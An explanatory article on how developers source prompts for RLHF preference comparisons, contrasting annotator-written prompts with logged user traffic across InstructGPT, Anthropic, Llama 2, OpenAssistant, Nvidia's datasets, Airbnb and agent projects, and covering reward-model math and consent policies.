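# Annotator-written prompts and real user traffic as sources for preference comparisons

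## What is a preference comparison, and where does its prompt come from?

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two or more answers to it, and a judgement of which answer is better. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude collect tens of thousands of these comparisons and train their models on them, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule. The intuition, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

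The prompt is the message that the model has to answer, together with any earlier conversation. An annotator is a person, often a contractor or crowdworker, who writes prompts or judges answers for a dataset. An authored prompt is one that an annotator or a volunteer wrote in order to make a dataset. A logged prompt is one that someone sent to a working model or product and that the operator recorded. Most logs stay private, but a few collections of logged conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are public chat logs, open to anyone. During the cold start, before a product has users, the developer has no logs of that product to use.

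### From one prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, illustrates what the company's customers asked for with a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. To make a comparison from this request, a developer draws two answers from a model, usually one that has already been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Suppose one answer is a complete story and the other breaks off before the bear returns home. A judge reads both and picks the complete one. The developer can also use implicit feedback, which means inferring a judgement from what a user does or says next, such as complaining that the story has no ending.

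The developer then trains a reward model on many such records. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives

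P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The chance that one reply is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% for a reply that leads by one point, and 88% for a reply that leads by two. Adding the same constant to the scores of both replies to a prompt doesn't change this chance, so a 3 for the bear story and a 5 for a reply about taxes do not show that the tax reply is better.

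Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, θ, to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r))],

where E is the average over the dataset. If the reward model gave the judge's choice a 90% chance, that comparison has a loss of 0.11; if it gave the choice 10%, the loss is 2.30. Sorting the comparisons by kind of prompt turns the same average into

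L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ Lₖ(θ),

where pₖ is the share of kind k in the dataset and Lₖ the average loss on that kind. The shares pₖ make up the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of prompt occurs in a dataset or in use. If requests for stories make up 1% of the dataset, they carry 1% of the weight in training, however many users want stories. Ouyang and colleagues took care over this weighting. Their annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the loss divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than one with six.

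The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. Its objective is another average over prompts,

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

in which π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that start. Nobody judges these answers, so everything depends on whether the scores hold up on the prompts in this stage. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted very well how often crowdworkers would prefer an answer. They vouched for this only on data like the training set, and only for users whom their crowdworkers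 represent well. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO), but there too the loss is an average over the dataset's prompts.

### Why the mix of prompts matters

In an ideal case, the mix of prompts would hardly matter. A reward model with unlimited data and capacity could bring every Lₖ to its minimum at once, so any dataset that contained every kind of prompt would produce the same scores. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, for cases where the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the right output for each input stays the same. They show that if the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which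 includes minimizing the loss above, does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, without correcting for the change.

Even in that favourable case, the mix of prompts affects how much data the developer needs. The error in Ge and colleagues' theorem shrinks with the number of examples, but it also contains a factor that depends on how much the training inputs reveal about the parameters that matter in use. If the model learns a separate, equally large set of parameters for each of two kinds of prompt, A and B, this factor is proportional to t_A/s_A + t_B/s_B, where t is a kind's share in use and s is its share in training. If users send the two kinds equally often and the dataset is split 90/10, the sum is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1, or about 5.6. An even split gives 2, so the 90/10 dataset needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. If the dataset contained no B,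 no amount of A would compensate. The imbalance would matter less if the two kinds had more in common.

Actual reward models have limited data, limited capacity and gaps in coverage. When a model cannot represent the truth, errors on the kinds of prompt that are rare in the dataset add the least to the weighted average above. Ge and colleagues show that plain training is then no longer the best method, and that weighting each example by the ratio of its share in use to its share in training can do better. Their proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks do not have, so the theorem can guide work on reward models but is not guaranteed to hold for them.

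For example, a reward model might agree with the judges 80% of the time on prompts of kind A and 60% of the time on kind B, where chance is 50%. The developer's dataset and the part of it held back for testing are both 90% A and 10% B, so the test result is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%. Users, however, send the two kinds equally often, so accuracy on their prompts is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70%. A developer who tests only on held-back comparisons has no reason to suspect that accuracy is lower on users' prompts.

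Gaps of that size between kinds of prompt do occur. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on English-language comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, a standard test set for reward models. It was right on 90.4% of the safety items and 69.3% of the coding items. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow different stated preferences, reports a smaller gap for one Skywork model, which scored 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning.

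A fall like the one from 78% to 70% also appears in real data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another. One of their datasets, HelpSteer3, has logged prompts from users, and another, Anthropic's helpfulness data, has prompts written by crowdworkers. A model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% there and 61.0% on the Anthropic data. A model trained on the Anthropic data scored 72.6% there and 67.8% on HelpSteer3. The first model's 18-point fall overstates the effect of changing datasets, because the Anthropic comparisons are harder for any model to predict. On each dataset, the model trained on the other scored between 11 and 12 points below the model trained on that dataset. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long on average, but the two datasets also differ in their answers, labelling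 rules and size, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to the prompts.

### The writer and the judge

Labelling rules can undo the benefit of well-matched prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on coding comparisons, and it scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding items, lower than the 68.5% scored by a model trained only on science and engineering comparisons. They attribute this to having told annotators to consider comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark measures only whether the code is correct.

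Who writes the prompt and who judges the answers are separate choices, though phrases such as "human feedback" and "user data" blur them. Developers have combined these choices in several ways. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the crowdworker who typed a message also picked the better reply. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took prompts that users had sent to chatbots and paid annotators to judge new answers to them. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, visitors to a comparison website judged replies to their own prompts and could also declare a tie or reject both replies. UltraFeedback combines prompts from many sources with judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4. In *TaP* (2025), language models both write the prompts and judge the answers.

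| Who writes the prompt | Who judges the answers | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The same annotator | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
| User | Annotator | HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Website visitor | The same visitor | Arena 140K |
| Mixed sources | Model | UltraFeedback |
| Model | Model | TaP |

Users rarely judge answers to annotators' prompts, since a product shows people answers to their own prompts. Ouyang and colleagues warn that an annotator who sees only the text of a stranger's prompt may misread what the stranger wanted. Users know what they meant by their own prompts, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that they have no incentive to choose carefully and may click at random. Lambert also worries that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward flattery.

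### Where prompts enter

Developers use prompts to collect the comparisons that train the reward model, to train the policy with reinforcement learning, and to evaluate the result. These three sets of prompts can differ. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from both customers and annotators for the comparisons, only customers' prompts for reinforcement learning, and prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data for their main evaluation.

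A mismatch between these sets makes results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models, one on English comparisons and one on comparisons in other languages, and used each to train a policy on the prompts from its own training set. The multilingual reward model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), but its policy scored much lower on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts from real users (69.8 against 87.0). The starting model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard. The gap between the policies may come from the reward models or from the prompts used in reinforcement learning, because both differed between the two runs.

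### Between annotators and users

Many prompts come from volunteers and from visitors to model-comparison websites, who are neither paid annotators nor ordinary users of a product. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, an early open dataset in several languages. Visitors to comparison websites type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper on the best known of these sites, reports more than 240,000 votes from the site's first months. The site later became LMArena, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year. These visitors' prompts count as logged because they are real messages to working models, but the visitors send them on a site meant for comparing models.

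Shared transcripts are another source of prompts. Wang and colleagues drew their coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public by April 2023. These prompts come from real use, but the collection includes only conversations that users thought were worth sharing.

Datasets often combine several of these sources. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 human-ranked examples whose prompts come mostly from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data, with a small portion from real users of chat platforms. A prompt that a crowdworker typed in 2022 can therefore end up in a reward model's training data three years later.

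Language models now also write prompts. Lambert describes the usual method, in which a model receives a few seed examples and produces new prompts from them. *TaP* starts from a taxonomy of topics instead. Both methods can produce as many prompts as the developer's budget allows, but the mix of prompts depends on the seeds or taxonomy the developer picked, so it matches what users ask only as closely as those seeds or that taxonomy do.

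## How do developers get prompts before anyone uses the product?

Before launch, a developer can pay people to write as many prompts as its budget allows, but it cannot find out which prompts its users would send. People bring real tasks only to a model that can already help with them, and the developer wants examples of those tasks to build that model.

Customers of an earlier product don't always supply the prompts a new one needs. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, customers were already sending text to GPT-3 through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. But GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and Ouyang and colleagues report that customers seldom sent it the kind of instructions InstructGPT would have to follow.

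### InstructGPT's first prompts

OpenAI therefore asked its labellers, a team of 40 contractors, to write three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, they wrote any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several solved examples, such as a request to give the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets and the answers "positive" or "negative". For user-based prompts, they wrote prompts to match use cases that people had named in applications for the API's waiting list. The applications gave OpenAI some evidence about demand, but the labellers still had to guess how a customer would word a request.

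Labellers then wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. It put these early models on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models by hand, and repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from the Playground, and none came from customers' finished applications. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

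The balance between labellers and customers changed from one training stage to the next:

| Training stage | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first row overstates how many tasks the labellers thought up. OpenAI could turn a few-shot prompt with K solved examples into K training items, each using one example as the question and the other K − 1 as context. A labeller who wrote one instruction with five examples supplied five items. The prompts in the last row were cheap to collect because OpenAI did not have to pay anyone to answer or judge them.

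This route depends on customers who are willing to try an unfinished model, and OpenAI had a waiting list of them. Its labellers' prompts only had to produce a model good enough that customers would use it and supply better prompts, but they still made up a fifth of the reward model's training prompts.

### Anthropic and Llama 2

Anthropic had not released a product when it ran its 2022 programme, and crowdworkers wrote all of its prompts. According to Bai and colleagues, only one model, with 52 billion parameters, was available at the start. Anthropic had trained it to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This training used no human comparisons and made the model good enough to talk to.

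Anthropic had crowdworkers open conversations by asking a model for help with any task that could be done in text. The model gave two replies, the crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic discarded comparisons where the crowdworker had marked the weakest available preference.

The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. The original model produced the replies for the first 44,000. For the next 52,000, the model usually drafted 16 replies at a time, and a reward model trained on the first batch picked which to show. Models trained with RLHF produced the replies for the final 22,000, and Anthropic replaced these models roughly every week for about five weeks. The replies improved from batch to batch, and crowdworkers' follow-up messages may have changed in response,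 but the same workforce still wrote the opening requests.

That workforce was small. When Anthropic reviewed its contributors, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. It chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Bai and colleagues add that, because they discouraged repetition, experienced crowdworkers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. At four comparisons per conversation, the 118,000 comparisons come from roughly 30,000 conversations, which represent the needs of far fewer than 30,000 people.

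Meta, which runs some of the world's largest social networks, also turned to annotators for its Llama 2 chat models. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets, but found many of them too uniform and poor in quality. They set aside millions of those examples in favour of 27,540 others, none of which came from Meta's users. Annotators hired through outside vendors wrote both the prompt and the answer for each one.

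An annotator wrote a prompt and received answers from two variants of the model, with varying settings for randomness. The annotator then chose the better answer and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Touvron and colleagues preferred this two-way choice to more elaborate schemes mainly because it let them collect a greater variety of prompts. Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety separately, and for safety, they were asked to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which try to make the model misbehave. The researchers collected new comparisons every week, using answers from the latest models, so that the reward model would stay accurate on the kind of answers it had to score.

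The reward model had a cold start of its own. Until enough of Meta's comparisons had arrived, Touvron and colleagues trained it on public ones. These included Anthropic's data, two OpenAI datasets (summaries, and answers from a web-browsing model called WebGPT), two collections from online forums (StackExchange and Stanford Human Preferences, or SHP), and a synthetic set named after the model GPT-J. They later kept public data in the mix because they saw no harm from it. Their comparison of the datasets gives these averages, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

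| Dataset | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 88.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 46.4 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 336.0 | 35.1 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 48.3 | 188.9 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 200.1 | 240.2 |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 1.0 | 199.5 | 138.8 |
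| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 110.3 |
| Meta (safety and helpfulness) | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 31.4 | 234.1 |

The prompt column seems to count single messages, since Meta's full examples, including the earlier conversation, average 798.5 tokens. Meta's dataset has more than eleven times as many comparisons as Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and its conversations are longer. The forum datasets have much longer prompts, and unlike either company's annotators, the people who wrote them wanted the answers. But they were writing to other people, and they may ask a chat model for different things.

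Touvron and colleagues found that reward models kept getting more accurate as weekly batches of comparisons came in, with no sign of levelling off. But they tested the models mainly on comparisons held back from each batch, so the tests would not have revealed a mismatch between annotators' prompts and users' prompts.

### Volunteers who also played the assistant

The OpenAssistant project began without a working model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote most of the messages on both sides of each conversation. The project's website split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and quality, wrote competing replies as the assistant, ranked those replies, or continued the conversation as the user. The site then merged the rankings into a single order for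 each set of replies.

Writing prompts was so popular that the site had to run a lottery to decide which ones would get replies. Of the 66,497 conversations in the released dataset, 52,159 consist only of an opening prompt, and 10,968 are complete. Replies took longer to write, often because volunteers had to look things up, and the site awarded more points for them. A developer who lacks only prompts could get enough of them by appealing for volunteers.

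English and Spanish dominate OpenAssistant's messages, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to the project's roots in the English-speaking open-source community and to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the data. The guidelines also asked for "a diverse and challenging set of inputs", so volunteers who followed them were trying to test an assistant and may not have needed its help.

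### Other products' logs

A developer starting today can borrow prompts that people sent to someone else's model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia drew prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to better mirror real requests when training Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model. It removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the supervised fine-tuning data but kept them for preference training, where the model could learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Borrowed prompts reflect real use, but of a different product and by that product's users.

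The match is closer when a new system replaces an old one that does the same job. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers began with conversations handled by the previous automated system and by human support staff. They had plenty of conversations, but these included language errors and mistaken actions, and covered situations unevenly. Some read well even though the old system had taken an action that contradicted the customer's account or order. The developers therefore kept only complete conversations that passed their checks, chose among those to fill a fixed training budget, and then improved the wording without changing the agent's actions.

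Each of these steps could only remove conversations. If the old system usually mishandled one kind of request, most examples of it would fail the first check, and the training examples would under-represent such requests even though they remained in the logs. A developer collecting preference comparisons can avoid this by keeping the customer's message and having the new model answer it.

### Model-written prompts

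Nvidia took some prompts from public logs and had a language model write many more. Human annotators supplied only about 20,000 of the examples it used to turn the base model into an assistant. Its data-generation pipeline produced more than 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

Nvidia generated its prompts with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model. It prompted the model for broad topics and then for subtopics, and added some by hand, for a total of 3,000. For each topic, Mixtral wrote questions and requests for documents such as essays or newsletters. Its first questions were usually very short, so Nvidia had it add detail in a second step. For tasks about a given text, Mixtral wrote instructions to go with web documents. Nvidia also collected 17,000 mathematics keywords and 12,000 programming keywords and had Mixtral write problems around them. Some prompts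 also included format requirements, such as an answer in exactly three paragraphs. When models played the user in longer conversations, Nvidia gave them personalities and deleted polite phrases such as "thanks" to make the messages look more like real ones.

This let Nvidia control how many prompts of each kind it had, which it considered the main reason to generate prompts. To compare the synthetic single-message prompts with the LMSYS prompts, Nvidia had Mixtral answer both sets and scored the answers for helpfulness with its own reward model. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average, so Nvidia concluded that the LMSYS prompts were harder and more complex.

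These scores are more comparable across the two sets of prompts than Bradley–Terry scores would be, because Nvidia's reward model predicts ratings on a fixed scale. But answers to the logged prompts may have scored lower for reasons other than difficulty. Mixtral wrote the other set of prompts itself and may have favoured subjects it could handle. Real logs also contain vague, incomplete and unsafe messages, and even a good answer to one of these may not look very helpful. Still, the result shows that a developer who tested Mixtral on its own prompts would have overestimated how well it does on the logged ones.

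Airbnb was able to check its guesses about what users would type against what they later typed. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparation of a search box where travellers could say what they wanted in their own words. Before launch, the researchers gave people scenarios, such as a week-long solo work trip to a major city, and collected about 500 usable queries by asking what they would type. They then took pairs of listings from past searches, one that a guest had booked or looked at closely and one that had drawn less interest. They gave a language model each pair, with a survey query as a style guide, and asked it to write a query that the first listing would fit better. Because the model wrote each query to suit the first listing, that listing was already labelled as the better match.

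After launch they compared the results with 7,165 real queries:

| Source of queries | Average words | 1–2 words | 9 or more words | Divergence from real lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.4 | 34.9% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Survey | 7.2 | 15.6% | 27.6% | 0.15 |
| Model, with survey queries as guide | 6.2 | 3.9% | 10.8% | 1.01 |
| Model, with real queries as guide | 5.5 | 8.1% | 5.2% | 0.75 |
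| Model, with listings only | 6.0 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.51 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(q) log(P(q) / Q(q)),

where P(q) is how often length q occurs among real queries and Q(q) how often it occurs in the substitute. It is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when users often type something that the substitute almost never contains.

Survey respondents wrote longer queries than real users did, and the model's queries were longer still. Where a user typed "cabin", the model was liable to generate a query for a cosy mountain cabin near a ski resort. Wei and colleagues emphasise how much better their method did than other ways of generating queries, and the last row supports this. But the 500 survey answers were closer in length to real queries than the thousands of queries the model generated from them. Giving the model real queries as a guide helped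 only a little. The model did better on subject matter. The mix of features its queries mentioned, such as location or amenities, was about as close to that of real users as the survey's was.

Search queries are shorter than most chat prompts, so the details of these results may not carry over to chat, but Airbnb's response is still instructive. In the first weeks after launch, it added up to 200 real queries a week to the model's examples, sampling from every length band to keep them all represented. It began with ten synthetic queries for every real one and reduced that ratio as traffic grew. Even then, it kept generating synthetic queries because real traffic contains few unusual requests.

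### Computer-use and coding agents

Developers face the cold start again with agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. They mostly train these agents on demonstrations or on tasks that a program can check, with few preference comparisons, but they still need realistic requests. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, notes that no record of people using computers is comparable to the text that chat models learn from. The team instead had language models invent tasks from web pages. About 28% of the training tasks came from pages in chosen categories, such as film listings or hotels. Another 67% came from an agent that explored randomly chosen sites and revised its task as it discovered what each site could do. Those tasks tended to be simple. On the main collection of sites, a successful attempt took about five actions, compared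 with 28 for the hotel tasks.

A filter on the tasks made from chosen pages kept only those that were useful, needed no login, were fully specified and could be checked automatically. Without it, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to complete or verify, such as booking a flight with no destination. Such a task is defective for a training pipeline, but people do leave out details when they ask for help.

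The sequel, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), relaxed the filter. The developers kept vague tasks if a language model judged them realistic, and had another model play the user and fill in missing details when the agent asked. To get past logins, they built six imitation websites, including an email service with the inbox of an invented employee at a small IT firm. The new 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular websites, about 29 points more than Fara-7B. The developers had also changed the underlying model, the agent that produced the demonstrations and the checks on them, so the gain can't be credited to more realistic tasks. Internal studies with users found smoother interactions.

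Other projects pay people to come up with the tasks. For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), annotators designed and carried out more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 desktop programs. *OpenCUA* (2025) contributed AgentNet, a set of 22,625 human-annotated tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test set of long office and professional tasks, got about 90% of its tasks from a small group of trained annotators. They learned unfamiliar software from YouTube tutorials and manuals, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own jobs. The developers say they could not simply collect real workflows because companies rarely share them, and the workflows often involve sensitive data and in-house tools. The developers used model-written tasks only as a source of ideas.

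In this field, "real" can mean that a person carried out the task, whether or not anyone needed it done. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* describes its recordings as real-world interactions, although annotators made up the tasks. Authored tasks have an advantage for developers who want agents to work across a whole program. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a conflict between making tasks reflect what people do on a computer and covering every function the agent may have to operate, including those people seldom use. Its developers combined four sources, among them AgentNet and tasks generated from real documents and spreadsheets, and weighted the result towards office work.

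For coding agents, developers have a richer substitute for user prompts in GitHub issues, which are the bug reports and requests people post on software projects. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on many tasks made from such issues, with automated tests to check the agent's work. For other tasks, the model's developers started from selected web pages and worked backwards to queries a user might have typed.

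Issues record real problems, but people write them for the software's maintainers, not for a coding agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a private test set that the company behind the Cursor code editor built from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median task description was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, several of which draw on open-source projects. The median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. In one task, an engineer described a confusing error message in a line or two, pointed to a file and some logs, and asked for a fix. An agent trained only on carefully written issues gets little practice at working out what such a request means.

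### Staff as the first users

Cursor's engineers are unusually good stand-ins for its customers, because most of those customers are also programmers. But the engineers all work for one company, largely on its own code, and their habits change. Cursor's developers keep updating the test set as agents improve and people give them larger tasks, so the median task in the third version was more than twice as large as in the first. Cursor uses these sessions for testing and trains on a separate set of tasks, chosen to reflect the most common uses of the product.

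Meta tried to collect similar material from its workforce on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. The company argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing the BBC). Such recordings show how people work, but a developer must still infer what they would have asked an agent to do. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Later, in June, Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported that Meta had suspended the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company.

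## How does a user's message become a preference comparison?

A developer can build preference comparisons from the messages people type into its product. It gets permission to use the messages, selects some of them, removes those that nobody can judge, generates new answers with current models, and has a judge compare the answers. Each step drops some messages, rarely at random, so the prompts that reach a judge can differ a good deal from the full set that users sent.

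### From a customer's request to InstructGPT's training set

OpenAI showed InstructGPT's customers an alert every time they used the API, warning them that their data could be used for training. It repeated the warning in its developers' Slack channel when it launched the InstructGPT beta, and it treated this notice as consent.

OpenAI accepted at most about 200 prompts per organisation, which kept any one customer's repetitive requests from filling the dataset. Businesses often send the same request repeatedly with one part changed. One sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues asks for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents and then gives a product description, and a marketing firm might send thousands of versions of it. The 31,144 prompts in the reinforcement learning set averaged six per customer, which implies about 5,200 customers. A customer at the limit supplied 0.6% of the set.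 If OpenAI had accepted 10,000 prompts from the marketing firm, advertisements for parents would have made up about a quarter of the set.

The cap makes the dataset less representative of actual traffic. A task that one large customer runs a million times a day contributes at most 200 prompts. That suits a developer who wants the model to work for as many customers as possible, but not one who wants the average answer to be good.

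OpenAI also kept all of an organisation's prompts together when it divided the data into training, validation and test sets. If it had instead split the marketing firm's 200 advertisement prompts at random, with a tenth going to the test set, about 20 would have landed there, with 180 near-copies in the training set. A model could then have scored well by learning one template. Deduplication would not reliably have prevented this, because the product descriptions differ. When the data is split by organisation, the test set measures how well the model does for customers whose prompts it has not trained on.

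The number of customers represented in a test set matters as well as the number of prompts. The validation set for reinforcement learning had 16,185 prompts, but they came from only about 510 customers, an average of 32 each. A few heavy users could therefore affect the results more than the size of the set suggests.

OpenAI then sampled new answers from its models for labellers to rank, because a comparison needs more than the one logged answer. Customers' prompts could be distressing or offensive, so OpenAI chose labellers partly for how well they recognised and handled such material. The labellers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive and 7.9% as ambiguous.

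### How the judges' abilities shape the prompts

A developer can keep only the prompts that its judges can assess. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Nvidia dataset that took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT. The annotators were English speakers in the United States without coding expertise, so Nvidia filtered out prompts that were in other languages or contained code. It told annotators to skip any that slipped through, along with prompts that contained personal information or asked about the assistant itself.

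For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia hired software engineers and people fluent in other languages to judge responses to ShareGPT prompts it had previously excluded. Code makes up 22% of the resulting dataset, and languages other than English make up another 20%.

More prompts drop out after annotators judge the answers. Nvidia removed about 10% of the HelpSteer2 samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also removed every sample for which any annotator had marked both answers as invalid. These rules make the remaining judgements more consistent, but they also tend to remove requests on which reasonable people want different things, and requests that current models cannot handle at all, which a developer might most want its next model to handle.

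### Conversations that another model began

A developer can send a user's opening message to a new model unchanged. Later messages are harder to reuse because they respond to the old model's answers. In a sample conversation from Wang and colleagues, a user asks what to expect at a ski resort, then what activities there are. The assistant asks whether the user knows anything about skiing, and the user writes, "No, I'm a beginner." If a new model answers the second message with only a list of activities, that reply no longer makes sense.

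A developer with its own logs can keep the old answers as context and replace only the last one. Each user message then still follows from the answer before it, although the new model is trained to continue conversations that a weaker model began. Nvidia ruled this out for HelpSteer2 because other companies' models may have written the answers in ShareGPT, and their licences might restrict reuse. About 29% of HelpSteer2's samples come from the middle of a conversation, and for these Nvidia had to replace the assistant's earlier answers.

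Nvidia trained a 22-billion-parameter model to write the assistant's replies. The model's first input contained all the user's messages, with the assistant's replies marked as hidden. The model then wrote the replies in order, with the user's later messages as context. Nvidia first fine-tuned it on Anthropic's conversations, but found the replies too poor and added reinforcement learning. It trained the reward model on the competing replies in OpenAssistant, treating the reply that led to the rest of a conversation as better than the alternatives. The reward model therefore learned to favour replies that fit what came next.

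For each gap, the finished model wrote 16 candidates, and Nvidia ranked them by three scores:

- the score from the reward model trained on OpenAssistant;
- the probability that a model trained to imitate users gave to the user's actual next message;
- a score for general helpfulness and safety.

The candidate with the best average rank went into the conversation. In one example, a user wants to calm an acquaintance who is about to resign. The new reply suggests humour, and in the next message the user asks for a joke about resigning.

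That exchange reads naturally, but the model already had the request for a joke in its input when it suggested humour. A deployed assistant can't see the user's next message, so these conversations probably run more smoothly than real ones. If a user complained that an answer had missed the point, the new answer must either miss the point too or make the complaint unfair. The replacement also can't show what the user would have typed after a better answer, and some users would have stopped there.

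Nvidia's researchers read a sample of the results and found that most conversations were coherent, but some contained contradictions or unhelpful replies. They told annotators to judge only the last reply, even if the conversation before it was nonsensical. The comparison is still fair because both answers follow the same conversation, but the reward model is trained partly on conversations that no user had.

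For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a simpler method. The 17 models that supplied the final answers also wrote the intermediate ones, and annotators never saw the original replies. The models' replies are closer to what an ordinary assistant would write. But if the models saw only the conversation so far, as chat models normally do, they could not fit their replies to the user's next message. The conversations were also longer than in HelpSteer2, so there were more places where a reply and the next message might not match.

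### Whose messages developers may use

InstructGPT's logged prompts came from API customers. OpenAI now trains on API content only if the customer agrees, but it trains on ChatGPT users' content unless they opt out, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Data Use*, a third-party record of OpenAI's privacy policy. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to their settings. Its system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users as training data, alongside information from human trainers and researchers. These disclosures cover training in general, so they do not show how many user prompts end up in preference comparisons.

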